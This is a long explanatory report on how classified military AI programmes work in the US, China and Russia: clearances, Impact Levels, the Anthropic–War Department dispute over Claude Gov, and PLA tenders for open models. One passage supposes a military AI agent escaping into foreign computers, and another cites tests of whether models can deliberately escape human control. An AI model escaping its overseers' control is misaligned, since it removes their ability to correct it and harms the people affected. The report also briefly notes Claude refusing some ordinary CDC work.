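# Advanced AI in classified military programmes and the limits of information sharing between great powers

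## What classified programmes are and what rivals need to know about them

Classified military AI is AI that a state builds or runs in programmes that only people with security clearance may legally know about. In 2026 it became a practical problem for relations between the great powers. On 1 May the US War Department (formerly the Department of Defense) announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy their advanced AI on its classified networks. In September Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua confirmed the agreement in *Urgent* (2026). The two countries had last held official AI talks more than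 two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

Talks about risk depend on information, but states share the least about the systems they value most. How much rivals can still reduce the danger depends on exactly what is secret and on what a rival would need to know for a given kind of agreement to work.

### Levels, special access and classified networks

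The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The level reflects how much harm a leak would do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but the person must also need the information for an assigned task, a condition known as need-to-know. A top secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who works on submarines to read classified files about spy satellites.

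Some classified work belongs to special access programmes, each of which has its own list of admitted people and its own handling rules in addition to those of its ordinary classification level. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) governs these programmes. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, divides them by purpose into programmes that develop or buy new systems, programmes that protect intelligence operations, and programmes that support sensitive military activities. Any of them could include an AI model, as a product under development, an analyst's tool or part of an operation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, a programme may contain compartments, which may contain sub-compartments, which may in turn contain individual projects. Someone working in one compartment may know nothing about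 another. A diplomat negotiating over AI may therefore have no access to some of the work that a commitment would restrict.

A classified network is a government computer network, separate from the public internet, that the government has approved for secret data. The US military grades its networks by "Impact Level". According to Breaking Defense (2026), Impact Level 6 networks handle secret data, while Impact Level 7 is only a semi-official term. The May agreements cover both levels, so outsiders cannot fully tell from the labels what the networks hold.

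### Models, weights and compute

The companies are supplying these networks with frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses that term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day across many tasks. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

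Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to get answers or actions. Both need compute, the processing power of AI chips, which analysts measure in operations or numbers of chips. The amount needed can vary enormously. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that creating the largest models of that time took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Small changes to a finished open model and a modest amount of inference cost only thousands of dollars on ordinary consumer hardware.

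Training an advanced model takes far more chips than running a copy of it, which makes military use easier to hide. A company can train a model in a commercial data centre that anybody can photograph, and a military can then copy the weights onto a closed network. A rival watching the data centre learns little about how the military uses the model. The difference in chips shrinks when a military runs a model at scale, because thousands of copies working at once also need a great many chips.

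Compute is the easiest AI input to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a state can count, restrict and detect in large clusters. Most proposals for verifying compliance with AI agreements therefore start with chips.

### Known, outlined and hidden programmes

A rival faces very different problems depending on how much the owner of a secret programme admits.

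The May agreements are an example of a known programme with secret contents. The War Department named the companies, the two network levels and the general purposes, which include combining data and helping people in combat make decisions. It did not disclose the models, the sums or the missions. Chinese researchers read such announcements, and Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), on the boundaries of American military AI, takes the companies, networks and stated purposes from this one. A rival with only the public statement knows whom to watch and roughly why, but cannot tell how well the systems perform or how far officers rely on them.

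Sometimes a government confirms that a programme exists, and perhaps gives its name, but keeps nearly everything else secret, including who takes part and what the work is for. A special access programme can count as "acknowledged" even if the government discloses no more than this. A rival can then ask about the programme in negotiations but has very little information with which to judge the reply.

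The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is itself secret. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket project that once had this status. The Pentagon must still report unacknowledged programmes to Congress, but it may exempt a few "waived" programmes from the normal reporting. By the Federation's account, only eight senior members of the defence committees may learn of these. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) allows slightly wider access, for the chairs, ranking minority members and staff directors of the defence and intelligence committees. The United States is unlikely to officially notify Beijing of a programme that it keeps secret from most of its own legislators.

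A rival may know more about a classified programme than its owner admits, perhaps from satellite photographs or a spy inside the building. Hiding a programme breaks an agreement only if the agreement requires the state to declare it. Arms controllers call a programme covert if the state hides it from the other parties despite that requirement. A declared programme is not covert, however little outsiders know about its contents. An arms-control arrangement has to tolerate some secrecy about declared programmes, or no military would join it.

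### What each form of risk reduction requires

States that distrust each other can reduce the danger of a technology in a few ways, which differ in how much each side must reveal.

The most ambitious kind of agreement is a limit on what states may build or do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs. A limit can also apply to use. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to major operations only. The first rule would cover routine targeting and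 logistics, while the second would cover little more than the order to attack. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, treats turning such goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task, which has not yet been done in public for the two presidents' understanding.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another state is keeping an agreement. A state can do part of this alone, using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are known as national technical means. The rest requires the other side to cooperate through declarations, inspections or monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues argue that national technical means can show a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but cannot reliably track the computations inside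 its data centres. They still see an important role for these means in making it harder for a state to leave sites out of its declaration.

The same authors explain why verification matters so much through the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by cheating an honest partner, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both keep faith. Cooperation can last only if each player can notice cheating and respond to it, and it lasts more easily the sooner that happens. A small example gives a sense of the effect. Suppose a pact is worth 3 points a year to each side while both keep it, cheating an honest partner is worth 5, and an open race is worth 1. Each side values next year at 90 per cent of this year, and the pact ends for good once cheating comes to light. A state that cheats then loses by it if the other side finds out within six years, and gains by it if the secret holds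 for seven. In general the pact survives when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where T is the yearly value of cheating, R that of the pact, P that of the race, δ the weight on the following year and k the number of years that cheating stays hidden. The left-hand side falls as k grows. Slow detection therefore damages a pact in the same way as a government that cares little about the future.

States do not always insist on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to a belief among the great powers that secret violations would not seriously threaten them. Agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention took decades because negotiators first had to work out how to verify compliance. Harack and colleagues expect states to want strong assurance for a major AI agreement because the strategic value of AI may be so high. The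 main obstacle they identify is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also show an enemy what to exploit.

Confidence-building measures are less demanding. Notices, visits, exchanges of data and similar steps lower the risk that one side misreads the other, but do not limit any weapon. Harack and colleagues note that states do not design them to be verifiable. This makes them easy to agree on, but the receiver has to take the information largely on trust. In AI, the most likely subject is safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of ways to test whether a model can, for instance, discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. A state can share such a test without revealing its own models' scores, which is probably why the idea has progressed this far. Testing methods are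 on the agenda of the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A crisis channel, such as a hotline, is also a confidence-building measure, but the states using it have to share information about a particular system at a particular moment. Suppose an AI agent from a military programme has escaped into foreign computers. To give a useful warning, the state running the programme would have to explain what the agent can do, what it was doing and which safeguards have failed. If the programme was unacknowledged, the warning would itself disclose a classified fact, and someone would have to authorise that disclosure during the incident. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new US-China channel, or what each side would tell the other.

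The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compute capacity, location, protocols, data and particular applications as possible subjects of AI verification. Rivals first need to know whether a programme exists and what its models can do.

| Information | Limits | Verification | Confidence-building measures | Crisis channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes, including any undeclared programme | Yes | For the system in the incident |
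| Location | No | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Quantity of compute | For a cap on training | For a cap on training | Sometimes | No |
| Capability | In outline, to decide what to limit | If the limit is on capability | In outline | For the system in the incident |
| Safeguards | If the rule requires them | If the rule requires them | Yes | Those that failed |
| Use | For a rule on use | For a rule on use | In outline | What the system was doing |

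Verification requires the most information. A state can show that a declared data centre obeys a rule by opening up that one site, but showing that it has no other data centre is harder because it has to account for its whole territory.

Location and quantity are the easiest things to learn from outside. An article in War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible. Once a rival has identified them, an agreement could require the owner to produce logs of their use. Capability is difficult to establish even without secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current methods for understanding the inside of a model are too weak to verify to another party how it works, so a government that wanted to be entirely open about a classified model could not fully prove what it had.

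Rules on how militaries use AI are the hardest to verify, because the evidence lies in operational orders and in software on closed networks. The understanding that Bessent described, with a human in every major military decision, is one such rule. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, but they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

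## How the United States runs commercial AI models on classified networks

The best-documented commercial model on these closed networks is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. In early 2026 Anthropic and the War Department had a dispute over how the military could use it, and the resulting lawsuits revealed technical details that are usually secret. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

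### Contracts and clearances

Anthropic's model Claude became available on classified networks through companies that already worked there. Under a 2024 arrangement, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, offered Claude together with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The military dealt with a main contractor, which dealt with Anthropic.

A year later, in July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The public announcements gave little detail, but a freedom-of-information lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract records. The Intercept based *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) on those records.

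The records show that the companies and the military agreed to share a good deal of information. The military could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would report how well their models performed and forecast the risks of future models. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. A developer can therefore learn about general military needs before its model enters a classified network. The public sees less, because the government redacted its descriptions of products it later added to the contracts.

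Under the arrangement, the military also learns about the dangers of future models partly from the companies that sell them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

A company also needs a security clearance for its premises before it can support classified projects. Anthropic received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Building a secure site can take a newcomer several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*. The proposal cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in 2024, in which 44 per cent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Contractors that already have access,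 such as Palantir, can act as gatekeepers for other companies' models.

### What Impact Levels 6 and 7 cover

The cloud service hosting the model needs its own approval, at the Impact Level that matches the data it will handle. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information, including "controlled unclassified" material, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. Classified data requires at least Level 6. Claude gained approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

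Level 7 has no comparably clear public definition. The War Department used the term in its May 2026 announcement without explaining it. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes level 7 as the most stringent grade, for clouds that handle top secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information. Breaking Defense uses the term for the most highly classified systems. Neither description makes clear whether a model approved at level 7 can be used in special access programmes. A rival can infer from the label that the Pentagon wants AI to work with top secret data, but not how many compartments the models will have access to.

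GenAI.mil, the military's best-known AI service, opened in December 2025 as a level 5 platform for unclassified work. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million personnel had used it and had set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The War Department published these figures in the same announcement as the classified agreements, but gave none for use on the classified networks.

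Approval can take a long time even for unclassified work. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing.

### From the laboratory to a military user

Anthropic makes Claude Gov models specifically for national security customers, and the War Department has used them since March 2025. Until delivery, the company knows more about the model than anyone else, including how it trained the weights and how they performed in its own tests. It then gives the model to the department or to a main contractor. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no further role in deployment.

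The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it for real work. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the department's feedback. The military may therefore know more than Anthropic about how well the model does military work, while the public has only the results of tests on commercial versions.

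Once approved, the model runs in an isolated cloud. In an ordinary commercial service, the developer can usually scan customers' prompts for misuse and cut off an account, but prompts on an isolated network do not leave it. The cloud operator provides and maintains the chips, so it must know roughly how much computing capacity the military uses. Its cleared staff may also be able to read the prompts, depending on terms that are not public.

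A model on its own responds only to the material someone gives it. To make it useful in operations, the military connects it to larger systems such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Cleared officers see the model's answers on the operations they work on, but outsiders have learned about such uses mainly from press reports. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* mentions another reported use, in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

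A deployed Claude model does not learn from use, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which is tested before it replaces the old one. The version on a classified network can therefore lag behind the public one, and outsiders have no regular way to find out when the military switches versions.

Congress has a legal right to some information, but what it receives can lack detail. When the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, excluded Anthropic from sensitive military systems in March 2026, the law required him to determine that no milder measure would work, notify congressional committees and explain his reasons. The district court noted that his letters did not describe any milder measures the department had considered. Committee members may have learned more in closed briefings.

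### What a developer can still monitor

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and isolation weakens two of them. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and the effects remain in the weights wherever they run. On its commercial service, the company also uses software that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov has a more limited tool that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot stop the model or change its behaviour.

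The remaining layer is the usage policy, in which customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. The military version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court described this policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means, read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model.

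According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

A developer may still hear about a use of its model through business partners. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation during a conversation with a software vendor. By Michael's account, Anthropic had also suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic would have learned directly about some of the most sensitive uses through such calls. Michael thought they would give the company an "approval role" in military decisions.

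Without such a channel, a developer influences the model's use mainly by shaping what it will refuse to do before delivering it. Refusals can cause trouble even in harmless work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help adapt it to the agency's work.

The Pentagon has tried to limit refusals by contract. It asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The phrase appears in a document that the government released as a final contract. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that it rejected the clause and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The request is well documented,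 but it remains uncertain whether the clause was ever in force.

OpenAI may be able to learn more about how the military uses its model than Anthropic could. An amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which direct operations in the field. These engineers could see how officers use the model but could not lawfully describe classified work to colleagues who lack the necessary clearance. A few OpenAI employees might then know about a problem that the company's safety researchers and executives could not discuss.

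The district court's findings and the records that The Intercept obtained allow a partial comparison of the companies' terms:

| Company | Publicly known limits on use | Publicly known oversight after delivery | Contract for classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Risk scores that the company cannot see | Refused the terms offered in early 2026 |
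| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Engineers inside the military; a "System Oversight" section, entirely blacked out | Released in part |
| Google | "Lawful operational use" | None in the papers released | Not released as of September 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | None in the papers released | Not released as of September 2026 |

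The blanks for Google and xAI are weak evidence that these companies have no oversight, because the government had not yet released the contracts most likely to mention it. The limits for OpenAI come from the company's own statement. OpenAI also agreed to "lawful operational use" in May 2026, so its limits may only repeat what the law already forbids. The redactions make it hard to tell whether they go further. A rule based on legality also leaves much to the judgment of the department's own lawyers, and outsiders rarely see their advice on secret operations.

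### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

The conflict with Anthropic began in autumn 2025. According to the district court, the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil when the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Intercept instead links the final break to a follow-up contract for classified networks. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

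Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department held that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

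On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the War Department and some others. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

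The department justified the exclusion with a memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government largely abandoned this argument in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Any developer could still train a harmful behaviour into a model before delivery, and the military would have to find it through testing.

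The department had excluded Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that it was the Secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

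The outcome will affect how much outsiders can learn about classified AI. Most of the technical facts about Claude Gov became public only because Anthropic objected openly and then sued. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Other suppliers now have more reason to keep their concerns private.

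### Eight new suppliers and the move away from Claude

The agreements of 1 May 2026 were partly a response to this dispute. Michael said that depending on one partner had been irresponsible. The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some develop models, while others, such as Microsoft and AWS, mainly provide the infrastructure to run them, so the list does not mean that eight different frontier models are being used with secret data.

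A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies in the announcement already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The department gave no dates for when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether every company already had full authorisation to work on the classified networks.

Moving existing work to the new suppliers took months. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by around the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the transition was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven had switched months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael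 did not specify whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or computing work, and as a leading opponent of Anthropic he had an interest in reporting a smooth change.

At least one part of the department may have continued using Anthropic's technology through a new model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts US signals intelligence, reportedly began using Claude Mythos in spring 2026. At the time, Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Breaking Defense mentioned the reports in May, and the district court cited similar ones about the NSA and NASA. The court also found that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos and given government partners access. If the reports are right, a foreign analyst who took the public ban literally would have misjudged which models American intelligence was using.

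### Training on classified data

Until 2026, language models on these networks could answer questions using classified documents that users supplied, but they could not be trained on those documents, so their weights stayed the same. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

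According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would train a copy of a model on the secret material in security-accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. The Pentagon intended to begin with trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

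Training on classified data would put some of the secrets into the model itself. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. Anyone who stole the weights might then be able to extract that intelligence. Need-to-know rules would also become harder to apply, because a model trained on files from several compartments might reveal the contents of one to a user with clearance only for another. The military might have to train separate models for separate groups of users.

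The plan would also make public tests less informative. A test measures the behaviour of a particular set of weights, together with the instructions and software around them. If the military runs the same weights as the public, much of what outsiders have measured still applies. But a public model might be poor at recognising mobile missile launchers in satellite images, while a copy trained on thousands of secret, labelled images does it well. Chinese officials who relied on the public results would then underestimate the danger to their missile forces. The extra training might also remove refusals or introduce new errors that only cleared testers could find.

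Claude Gov already differed somewhat from the commercial version, so public tests were an imperfect guide to it even before the plan to train on secret data. That would make the two versions differ more, and outsiders might not notice the training, because small changes to a finished model take too little compute to show up in satellite images of data centres.

It is not publicly known whether the trials took place or whether any training on classified data has begun. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a related project under way with a War Department customer to speed up intelligence work by further training an existing model. This does not establish that the project used classified data.

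Scale AI's service adapts open models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. The military or a contractor can retrain an open model without involving its original developer, who may never learn of the changes. Chinese laboratories can download and test the original version, but not the military's retrained copy.

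## What can be known about military AI in China and Russia

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertises many of its purchases on a public website. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, estimate that the site posts around 25,000 notices a day, a small number of which concern AI. Foreign researchers rely heavily on these notices because China treats the deployment of AI in its weapons as a state secret, as Reuters noted in a 2025 review of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers.

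### State firms, universities and private vendors

The most detailed study of the PLA's AI suppliers is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. It counts 1,560 winners and looks more closely at the 338 that won at least twice. It sorts these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

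The vendors were the largest group, with 243 of the 338, and won the most contracts, 764. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, against about $747,000 for state firms, which received some 63 per cent of the disclosed money. The leading state firm, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, won 114 between them.

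Some of the vendors are closer to the state than the label suggests. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has worked on Chinese government surveillance, and iFlytek executives reportedly backed its new owners. McFaul and colleagues are almost certain that many vendors in their sample have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

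An award notice names the winner and often the price, but does not show whether the company delivered a working system. The PLA does not publish its secret contracts, and about a quarter of the notices in the sample gave no price. Those with prices totalled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the PLA may have bought more AI or published more of its purchases. A company that does well in open bidding can also gain access to invitation-only contracts, so a supplier may disappear from the public record as its military work grows.

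Private companies in China can obtain clearance for secret projects, as they can in the United States. One company that has done so is Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker from northern China. According to Cheung and Lau, its eligibility for classified work allows it to compete with state firms, and it has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi for AI hardware. Its machines run mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

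In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article first published in The Diplomat, treats the ban as a sign that some of the capability in Chinese contracts exists only on paper. The PLA has also suspended or barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity vendors since 2024, several of them with qualifications for classified systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. These penalties were for misconduct in bidding, so they are weak evidence of how well the products worked, but they show that a clearance does not reliably indicate that a company can deliver what it promises.

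### Open models on closed networks

American companies supply the War Department with proprietary models under contract. A Chinese military unit has the easier option of running an open model, such as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its own servers, without the developer signing or delivering anything. Contractors such as 100 Trust can provide the hardware and adapt the model to the unit's needs.

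IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes PLA procurement records from an investigation of Chinese AI models that two US House committees published in November 2026. In October 2024 the PLA sought models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. In May 2026 it requested comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network without internet access, where it intended to use them to write software and build AI agents. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment for practising attacks on computer systems and defence against them. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

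Some developers may be more involved than the open licences require. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits the committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The public report lists a classified annex at the end (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Some of what the United States knows about Chinese military AI is therefore also secret, and outsiders cannot judge how much stronger the hidden evidence is.

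One part of the Chinese programme is unusually easy to study because anyone can test the open models that PLA units start from. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a Zhipu model in 2026 and found that it had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model released until then. Chinese evaluators cannot download Claude Gov and do the same. But outsiders may not learn which model a PLA unit is using, because a unit that already has servers can install a newer one without publishing a tender.

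The hardware can be just as hard to detect. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The laboratory wanted to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects. Sixteen such chips fit into two servers, which no satellite would detect. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but could not establish how much of it the PLA uses.

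As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, train China's most capable models. This matters for any agreement on AI because commercial laboratories are easier to monitor than secret military ones. However, public tenders are weak evidence of who trains the models, because the Chinese state would have little reason to advertise for components if it were secretly training a frontier model of its own.

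American models have also contributed to Chinese military systems through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model intended to run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old when they published the paper in 2025, so the case is evidence of a method more than of an advanced capability.

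PLA researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Supporters value DeepSeek because it can run on Chinese chips less advanced than the best American ones. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy object that its R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field, and that V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau also found Chinese evaluations that criticised tests for their small samples, and analysts who feared leaks or manipulation through open-source code. Officers with these doubts may buy a model for trials but never trust it enough to use it in a war.

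### What tenders can and cannot show

Requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes a product and invites companies to bid, give a better idea of its aims than award notices do. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and consulted the original Chinese text.

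The requests covered every domain of warfare. The PLA wanted AI to detect submarines from underwater sound, track satellites, fuse data from many sensors and advise commanders. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another would collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages to produce deepfakes. Much of the list targeted American strengths, particularly at sea and in space. Probasco and colleagues were surprised at how openly the PLA described such sensitive projects. They think it did so partly to reach commercial companies that had never worked for the military.

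That motive affects which requests are in the sample. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The three researchers plausibly interpret this as a sign of rapid experimentation. But large and secret projects would probably go to established suppliers without a public notice, so the visible purchases would look small and experimental even if the programme as a whole were not.

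The requests are also hard to classify. The researchers counted a request as AI-related if it supported AI or autonomous technology, so the category includes data management and virtual reality as well as language models. Some requests used a Chinese phrase that translates as "target detection" but can also mean ordinary object detection in images. The researchers therefore did not count requests by technique or task. They also could not tell which requests had led to working systems. The notices are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check its examples.

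A narrower study by Cheung and Lau for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, covered PLA notices from about six months of 2025. It found dozens that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek, and private companies had won most of the contracts. This is stronger evidence of interest in DeepSeek than of its importance to the PLA as a whole, because at 25,000 notices a day the website would have carried about 4.5 million in that time. A search for the name also misses requests for a language model that don't specify which one.

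Reuters, which received the study before publication, reported that Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders. Its reporters saw a dozen that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown sample. QOSHE later described the study as covering hundreds of tenders for DeepSeek, far more than Cheung and Lau claimed.

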